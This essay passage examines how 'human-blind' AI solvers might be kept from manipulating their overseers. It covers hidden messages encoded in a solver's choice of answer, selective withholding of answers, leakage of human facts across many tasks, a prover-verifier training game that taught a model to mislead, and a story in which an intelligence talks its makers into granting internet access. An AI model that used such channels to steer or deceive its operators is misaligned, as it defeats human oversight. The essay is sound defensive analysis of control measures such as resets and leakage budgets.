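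Kumar and Garrabrant's argument leaves out the possibility that an AI that understands passengers would produce more good designs to begin with. By the same formula, if half of its designs were good, an approved one would have a 60% chance of being good, even though approval would still be weak evidence. The argument concerns how much people can learn from their own inspection, so it matters most when they have little other reason to trust the system.

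Kumar and Garrabrant point out that human-blindness doesn't make the audit fully independent. If engineers reject flawed designs and adjust the system until they see nothing wrong, they may select a system whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker than the pressure from a system that optimises for approval, because it acts only when people inspect the results.

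The argument applies much less when the auditor is a proof checker, because a checker has no tastes that an AI could exploit with a model of humans. A mechanical audit can still fail for other reasons, as Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. The argument applies fully to anything people judge by reading, including explanations.

A readable account may also differ from what the machine checked. According to Torres's summary, an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. A reader who followed the whole written proof would have understood an argument that Lean had never checked.

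### Training systems to be understood

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured the trade-off between correctness and legibility in a language model trained on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model's solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. The researchers then turned the training into a game in which the model played two roles. In the helpful role, they rewarded it for correct solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, accepted. In the sneaky role, they rewarded it for getting wrong solutions accepted. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

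As the game went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, although none of them had taken part in the training. The verifier was itself a language model, so what confused it probably resembled what confuses people. The model's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training on correctness alone. People also became worse at spotting the errors in the sneaky solutions. The game had taught the model both to write clearly and to mislead, so anyone with access to it could ask it to mislead.

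Later work suggests that systems become less legible unless something prevents it. In 2025, Arun Jose examined 14 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Training on results alone had often made that reasoning unreadable, especially on hard questions, though the final answers were in clear English.

Some improvement is possible without any model of the reader. Also in 2025, Alex Gu and colleagues trained a model to shorten Lean proofs, with Lean checking that each shorter version was still valid. The model shortened proofs by 87% on one set of competition problems and by 57% on a harder set. A human-blind solver could shorten its own proofs in the same way, removing detours like those in the Riemann proof. But length is only a rough measure of legibility, as the two editions of that proof show.

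The most encouraging experiment for human-blind design used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished its chosen plans from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from the games of strong human players. Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles.

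Schut's team chose examples, and the grandmasters worked out the patterns from them without a verbal explanation. AlphaZero needed no information about people, because the human knowledge came from the team's selection and from the players themselves. The study had four players and no comparison group, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The method also depended on the players' extraordinary skill. A village mechanic could hardly understand an unfamiliar valve from twenty unexplained examples. Well-chosen special cases might work for number theorists who face a proof like Alpöge's, and Rubinstein's guide already includes one worked in full.

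### Leaving the solver no choice of answer

If people can't understand an answer, they can't tell why the solver chose it over others that pass the same test. A pump specification may allow millions of designs. A hostile solver could pick one with a hidden weakness, or use its choice to encode a message. If N answers pass the test, the choice can carry up to log₂ N bits.

One proposal removes this freedom by asking for a single predetermined answer. The operators add a rule to the task, such as "of all the shortest valid answers, give the alphabetically first". In the colouring problem for the numbers from 1 to 5, the only triple is 3, 4, 5, and 24 of the 32 possible colourings are valid. A solver free to return any of them could convey almost 4.6 bits. With B for blue and R for red, the alphabetically first valid colouring is BBBBR, so under the rule the solver has to give that colouring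 or fail, whatever its goals are.

Confirming that the answer is the first valid colouring is the hard part. In this example, only BBBBB comes earlier, and it fails because 3, 4 and 5 are all blue. For 7,824 numbers, someone would have to rule out every earlier colouring. A program could build up the answer one letter at a time, starting by having a solver determine whether any valid colouring begins with B. A "yes" is easy to confirm because the solver can supply a colouring for the program to check and discard, but a "no" needs a proof that no such colouring exists, which could be enormous.

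Interactive proofs offer a way around this. A weak but reliable program sends unpredictable questions to a powerful but untrusted solver. In the standard illustration, a colour-blind person doubts that a red ball and a green ball differ. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not at random, and asks his friend whether he did. A friend who can't see a difference has to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that exchanges like this can confirm the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an unreasonable amount of time. That includes the "no" answers in the colouring problem. The solver's replies would go only to the checking program, and people would see just the final colouring.

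It is unclear how much extra work this would require of the solver. For proofs, the rule is even less practical. Nobody can show that a 76,000-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the shortest possible, and the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs would be very hard to read, with one-letter names, no comments and no helpful repetition. The solver couldn't add explanations, because the rule leaves it no choice about what to write.

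A predetermined answer can still be bad, like the pump with soft bearings. The rule only guarantees that any fault comes from the specification and not from the solver's choice.

The solver can also withhold an answer. Some problems will be too hard for it, and the operators can't easily tell whether it is unable to answer or choosing not to. Its choice of whether to answer can therefore convey up to one bit per question, even if the operators fix the timing of answers, as in the provability oracle. If a solver returned designs for one kind of reactor but never for a safer kind, engineers would probably build the first, even though every design they received was correct and predetermined.

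The operators could fix their list of questions in advance, so that the solver's failure to answer one can't change what they ask next, but this would make the solver much less useful for research. They could also give the same questions to other solvers, or include problems whose difficulty they know. These checks work worst on the hardest problems, where nobody knows whether a failure is suspicious. But a solver could steer people by withholding answers only if it could predict what they would do without them, and a human-blind solver would have little to base that prediction on.

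## What many queries and choices reveal over time

A single task gives a solver little basis for predicting its operators, but ten thousand tasks could give it more, because even formal tasks contain facts about people. For example, the clinic's pump specification limits power, force and grip height to suit human bodies, and it limits lead because lead in the water harms people.

A solver limited to mechanics and materials could treat the person at the pump handle as a weak motor that pushes back and forth somewhere above the ground. That would be enough to design the pump, but other tasks would add detail. The height of a stair depends on the length of people's legs, and the colour of a lamp depends on which wavelengths they can see. After enough tasks, the solver could have accumulated the contents of an ergonomics handbook.

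The handbook would hardly help the AI deceive anyone, but some engineering requirements reveal the mistakes people make, which would be far more useful to a manipulator than the strength of an arm. A specification for a factory press may require that the press start only when somebody pushes two buttons at once, too far apart for one hand, because people otherwise leave a hand in the press. An alarm may have to repeat until somebody acknowledges it, because operators miss alarms.

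More abstract tasks can also contain facts about people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that puzzles carry information about their designers, especially if the designers chose them to stand in for problems about people. For example, a scheduling puzzle might not mention workers but still forbid any item from appearing on more than five days in seven.

### Adding up the leakage

Write X for some fact about people, and Q₁ to Qₙ for the messages that reach the solver. The chain rule of information theory gives the total leakage:

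$$I(X; Q_1,\dots,Q_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X; Q_i \mid Q_1,\dots,Q_{i-1})$$

Each term is the information that one message adds for a receiver that already has all the earlier ones.

Suppose X is whether most clinics prefer a cheap pump or a durable one, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each order points to the right one 55% of the time. One order then leaks only 0.007 bits. But a solver that goes with the majority of 100 independent orders will be right about 84% of the time, and with 1,000 orders, more than 99.9% of the time. Together, the 1,000 orders can leak at most one bit, not 1,000 × 0.007 = 7 bits, because X has only two possible answers. Later orders mostly repeat what earlier ones revealed, so they add much less than 0.007 bits each.

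Messages can also reveal more together than they do separately. A file of pump designs labelled by customer number doesn't show who ordered what, and neither does a list of customers' names and numbers. Anyone with both can match the numbers and see who ordered each design. An operator who checks each message by itself could easily approve both.

For choices among answers there is a simple upper limit. If a person picks one of k designs, the choice C has only k possible values, so

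$$I(X; C) \le H(C) \le \log_2 k$$

Ten thousand choices among 16 designs can therefore leak at most 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. That is about 7,000 words of English, by Shannon's estimate of one bit per character. It is also enough to single out about 1,200 people among eight billion, at 33 bits each.

Real choices would usually leak much less. If clinics chose the cheapest of the 16 designs 90% of the time and otherwise chose evenly among the rest, each choice would carry 0.86 bits, and 10,000 choices would carry about 8,600 bits. Much of that information would reflect circumstances specific to individual orders.

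The tasks can carry more information than the choices. The pump specification contains nine numbers, and at about ten bits each, 10,000 such specifications could carry up to 900,000 bits. An operator who guards only the choices would miss most of the possible leakage.

### What a receiver can do with the bits

Thirty-three bits can identify a person only if the receiver has something like a list of everyone alive. Whether a message reveals other facts also depends on what the receiver already knows, since the message can contain a lot of information that the receiver can't interpret.

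In May 2023, an art project involving the European Space Agency (ESA) tested this by having an ESA spacecraft at Mars transmit a simulated alien message. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), a community of 5,000 volunteers needed ten days to extract the message from the radio data. Another year passed before a father and daughter found that it depicted five amino acids. ESA adds that the picture's meaning is still open. The senders and receivers were all humans who shared a planet and a knowledge of chemistry.

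A pretend message by the astrophysicist René Heller was easier to interpret. Heller posted about two million binary digits online, including two slides of mathematics and four images. According to the solutions that PHL (2016) published, readers could learn from the digits that the imaginary senders were 2.45 metres tall and lived for 180 years.

In this respect, a formal specification is more like Heller's message than ESA's. It has to define every term exactly because the solver has no human background to fill in the gaps. Those definitions also reveal to the solver what each number means, including the numbers that describe bodies.

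The amount of data is a poor guide to how hard a message is to interpret. In one online contest, people took two days to find the short program that had produced a file of numbers. *Challenge*, the follow-up, used a program of similar length, but its author would have been shocked if anyone had solved it. The first file was easy because it used a standard number format and each item was a simple function of two earlier ones.

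#### The pessimistic case

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is about a world where people are much cleverer than today and very good at interpreting data. Stars begin to flicker at one bit per second, and the flickers form a moving picture from another universe, with frames arriving ten years apart. People work out that universe's physics from the first few frames. Much later, they see beings with tentacles, who try to teach them the word for "rock". The people learn the beings' psychology, talk them into granting internet access, and build tiny machines in the beings' world before the beings suspect anything. For the beings, only three days have passed since the conversation began.

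Yudkowsky argues that the limit on what data can reveal is far higher than people assume. He accepts that one bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and that it reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

The story is a good warning against judging an interface by what a human reader could learn from it. But its receivers had advantages that a human-blind interface should deny to a solver. The first frame alone contained 4.2 million bits, about a hundred times as many as 10,000 choices among 16 designs can convey. It showed the senders' world, and later frames showed the senders themselves. The receivers also kept every frame, had the equivalent of half a billion years to think, and eventually held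 a conversation with the senders. A solver given a table of pump limits sees no pictures of people and isn't taught their language.

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal answered the passage about the apple. The first frames of a video reveal a great deal, but frame 2,001 adds very little to the first 2,000. Some effects are too faint to see. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with billions of times that force. Many theories also fit the same pictures. The apple could be falling because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or the video could be an animation, as it was in titotal's own example. No observer, however intelligent, can choose between such theories without measurements suited to the question.

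This argument is convincing about apples, and part of it applies to pumps. A solver will learn almost nothing about arms from the ten-thousandth limit on handle force. However, returns diminish only for repeated evidence about the same thing. The solver would learn something from the first alarm specification that it couldn't learn from any number of handles. A domain-restricted solver would also start with thorough knowledge of engineering, which titotal's imaginary AI lacked, so it would be much better at working out why a requirement exists. titotal grants that no real AI would be as constrained as the one in the example.

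### Recognising people by their code

Computer programs, which are formal texts that people write for machines, provide better evidence. Programmers leave traces of personal style in their code, much as writers do in prose. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) tested whether those traces survive compilation into machine instructions, which removes comments, layout and often variable names.

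"When Coding Style Survives Compilation" tested whether a classifier could tell who wrote a compiled program, using entries to a programming competition, Google Code Jam. The classifier was trained on eight programs by each programmer and tested on a ninth. Software translated the machine instructions back into a rough version of the original code and measured 53 features of it. The classifier identified the right programmer out of 100 in 96% of cases, and out of 600 in 83%. With 100 programmers, accuracy was still 89% when the compiler had optimised the programs as much as it could for speed, and 88% when other software had altered them to make them hard to analyse. On less tidy code from the public site GitHub, accuracy was 65% with 50 programmers.

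So a completely formal notation can still carry the six or seven bits needed to pick one author out of 100. The solver would have no list of names, but it could still infer that the same person probably wrote tasks 12 and 340, and combine what they reveal. Identification would also be harder because specifications are usually short. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven language models to recognise 463 developers and found too little evidence of style in snippets of fewer than 200 tokens (words, symbols or pieces of them). The pump specification is probably shorter than that.

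Dipongkor and colleagues also found that developers converge on the same solutions when a problem leaves them little freedom. In their collection of short puzzle solutions, accuracy was 64% for C++ programs and 94% for C# programs. They explain the gap by the similarity of the C++ solutions, but the comparison is weak because the C# programs came from only four authors and the C++ programs from 142. The general point is still plausible, and it favours narrow specification languages, which leave an author few ways to say the same thing.

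#### Can software remove the style?

Brennan and Greenstadt found that authors can drastically reduce recognition by hiding their style or imitating somebody else's, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026). The protection may not last once the reader adapts to it. *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) used programs by 30 authors who had all solved the same eight tasks. The researchers rewrote the code with 13 rules that standardised names, data types and control structures, and separately with Tigress, a program that scrambles code. They then tried to identify the authors with two classifiers, before and after retraining them on rewritten code.

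| Treatment of the code | Correct, original classifiers | Correct, retrained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% and 75% | |
| Standardised | 20% and 15% | 53% and 53% |
| Scrambled with Tigress | 3% and 3% | 25% and 12% |

Guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The 53% figure probably overstates the recovery, because that test mixed standardised programs with untouched ones. The scrambled-code test had no such mixture, and it shows that a retrained reader can find clues in text that looked completely anonymous before.

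Horlboge and colleagues also prove that no method can anonymise every program. A perfect method would have to give identical text to any two programs that do the same thing, because a classifier could use any remaining difference as a clue. It would also have to give different text to programs that do different things. Comparing the rewritten texts would then show whether any two programs do the same thing, but computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can decide this in general.

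The theorem applies to full programming languages but not necessarily to simpler ones. Software can sort the lines of the pump specification, round the numbers and convert the units, so that engineers with the same requirements send the same text. But the theorem does apply to the simulation code that defines terms such as `flow`. Operators could reduce that problem by making all engineers use one shared library of definitions.

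### Learning from verdicts alone

A system can sometimes exploit feedback that it can't interpret. Suppose a competition hides the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions and tells entrants only whether each answer sheet scores above 50%. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can submit 1,000 random sheets, reverse the answers on those that don't score above 50%, and then answer each question by a majority vote of the sheets. The resulting answers will be right about 60% of the time, but the entrant will still do no better than chance on new questions.

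Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this kind of attack in 2015, in research on what happens when people reuse the same test data and let each result guide their next attempt. The 1,000 verdicts contain at most 1,000 bits, so the attack stays well within the limits above. The entrant needs no background knowledge because they can use the verdicts without understanding any of the questions.

A solver that submits thousands of designs and gets a yes or no for each could do the same. It might learn which faults its reviewers accept even if it has no concept of a reviewer. The earlier point that bits are useless without background therefore applies to facts the solver would have to interpret, but not to feedback on its own answers.

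In ordinary use, the effect seems to be small. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but those that had done best on the old test generally did best on the new one too. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to the new photographs being slightly harder. This result is reassuring about honest reuse, but much less so about a solver that is rewarded in training for every approval, because such a solver would resemble the entrant with the random sheets.

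### How information accumulates

Leakage builds up only if something carries it from one task to the next. The most obvious carrier is a memory that the solver keeps between tasks. Another is retraining, if developers use the logs of past tasks and choices to improve the solver. A solver that stops running after it answers never receives the clinic's choice of the fourth pump out of eight, but a later version trained on the log does.

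The operators can also carry information from one task to another. If an engineer pastes the solver's design from last month into a new task and asks for an improvement, the solver receives whatever that design contained. Since the solver had some freedom in choosing the design, it could have included a message for its later self.

Rejecting and rebuilding whole systems can also select, more slowly, for flaws that inspectors don't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. The limit on choices applies here too. If engineers build up to 20 versions and keep the first that passes inspection, their choice of version conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. That is enough to select a property that only one version in 20 has, such as a fault that inspectors tend to miss.

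Engineers reveal much more by debugging than by accepting or rejecting versions. An engineer who rejects a version usually changes its code or training data, and those changes reflect what the engineer thought was wrong. Even so, an engineer may inspect only 20 versions in a year, while a solver with a model of what the engineer approves could test a million designs against that model in an afternoon.

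### Limiting what accumulates

Drexler proposed resetting the system so that every task starts from the same saved copy. This reduces the sum in the chain rule to a single term, because the solver has only the information in the current task and cannot combine ten thousand weak hints from separate tasks. Drexler adds that a system that always starts in the same state behaves more consistently and is easier to debug. Developers could also remove a specialist's ability to learn after training.

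Resets don't hide facts that a single task contains, so every pump specification would still describe a human arm. Resets also make conversation awkward, because the engineer has to resend the whole history with each follow-up question, and a long history reveals more at once. And the solver can't benefit from experience, so if a thousand tasks depend on the same difficult lemma, it has to prove the lemma a thousand times.

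A catalogue of past results, like the one in Drexler's engineering system, would avoid this waste. Its compact standard form leaves little room for personal style or hidden messages and tends to make results more widely useful. If people decide what to store, the catalogue still leaks some information, because its contents show what they found worth keeping. Using a fixed rule based on novelty and measured performance to choose what to store would prevent this.

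Fixing the list of questions in advance guards against a solver that withholds answers. It would also limit leakage, with the same drawback for research. The list would still reflect the interests of the people who wrote it, but it couldn't reveal how they reacted to the answers.

#### A budget for leakage

Differential privacy, a method that statisticians use to publish figures about people without exposing individuals, suggests another way to control accumulation. A randomised procedure M is differentially private at level ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

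$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

A small ε means that one person's record hardly affects the output. If an organisation uses these procedures repeatedly on the same data, the ε values add up, so it can set a limit on the total in advance and stop when it reaches that limit. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that the same kind of noise lets researchers safely reuse test data for many more questions.

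Suppose a manufacturer asks 1,000 clinics whether they want a wide handle, and software reverses each answer with a probability of one in four. Each answer carries 0.19 bits instead of one, and ε is about 1.1. The manufacturer can still estimate the share of clinics that want a wide handle to within about three percentage points. But the method is unreliable for designing a single clinic's pump, because about a quarter of the clinics would get the wrong handle.

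A more basic problem is that differential privacy's noise protects the wrong facts for a human-blind solver. It hides facts about individuals and deliberately lets through facts about the population, such as the kind of warning that most operators ignore. A manipulative solver could do more with the population facts. The idea of a budget is still useful. Operators could add up log₂ k for every choice that reaches the solver, and return to a clean copy when the total reaches, say, 1,000 bits. The budget would limit the amount of information but not its content, so operators would still have to keep out tasks about alarms and inspections.

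### Tasks that any civilisation might set

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad, argues in *Side-channels* that developers can prevent an AI from learning any particular facts about human psychology by choosing its training inputs carefully. His criterion is that the inputs should be just as likely in "an alternate universe where AI was built by octopus minds". In his example, the octopuses have silicon-based bodies and their atoms follow the Bohr model, an early and incorrect theory of the atom.

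Bayes' rule shows why this works. Write A for our world and B for the octopuses' world:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{inputs})}{P(B \mid \text{inputs})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{inputs} \mid A)}{P(\text{inputs} \mid B)}$$

If the inputs are equally likely in both worlds, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however intelligent the system is. This answers the objection that a clever enough AI could infer the hidden facts, because inputs that meet the criterion give it no evidence about them.

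Dalrymple's best example is a program that learns Go by playing against itself. A simulator that applies Newton's laws to objects with random shapes would be more useful for engineering but somewhat riskier. He considers ordinary collections of internet text and video clearly unsuitable.

#### Clues from the computer

The computer must also keep other information out. Dalrymple would run the system without a clock, network access or a source of randomness, so that its results depend only on the inputs. Commenters objected that the hardware itself reveals information. For instance, when a computer adds a long list of numbers, the rounding errors can reveal how it divided the work among its processors. One commenter counted a few bits of information for each convention in the standard number format and warned that they add up.

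Dalrymple replied that many of these conventions are natural. He expects at least 10% of alien computers to share our way of storing extremely small numbers, so that convention would reveal at most 3.3 bits. He would filter out details that vary between manufacturers. Random memory errors could also reveal information, but by his figures, a training run the size of GPT-3's would have at most about a 6% chance of any occurring. Other commenters doubted that anyone could make a modern processor perfectly predictable. Dalrymple agreed that developers don't do this by default, though systems that run contracts on blockchains already need programs to give exactly the same result on every machine.

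His argument covers only what enters the system. A solver's answers can still influence the people who read them.

#### The pump again

The clinic's specification clearly fails the test, since octopuses would be unlikely to ask for a handle between 0.7 and 1.5 metres above the ground. The engineer could hide the clinic's limits by asking for a table of pumps that covers every combination of 20 values for each of five limits, and reading only the entry that fits the clinic. The solver would never learn which entry that was. But the table would contain 3.2 million designs, which would take far more work and give the solver many more places to hide something. The column headings would also still suggest that somebody has to hold the pump.

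Most engineering is harder to disguise. A request for a cheaper computer chip has to describe existing factories, materials and suppliers, all of which would be different in a world of octopuses. Even a list of theorems reflects the taste of the mathematicians who compiled it. Only narrow tasks, such as finding the stiffest arrangement of a given number of rods, are likely to pass.

However, Dalrymple applies the criterion to training, where information builds up in the network. Developers could apply it strictly there and allow some facts about people in individual tasks, since a reset would erase them. The solver might learn mechanics from random simulated objects and first encounter a pump in the engineer's specification. That specification would have to supply much of what an ordinary engineer takes for granted, including the price of steel and the strength of the local well rope, so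 each task would contain more information about the human world.
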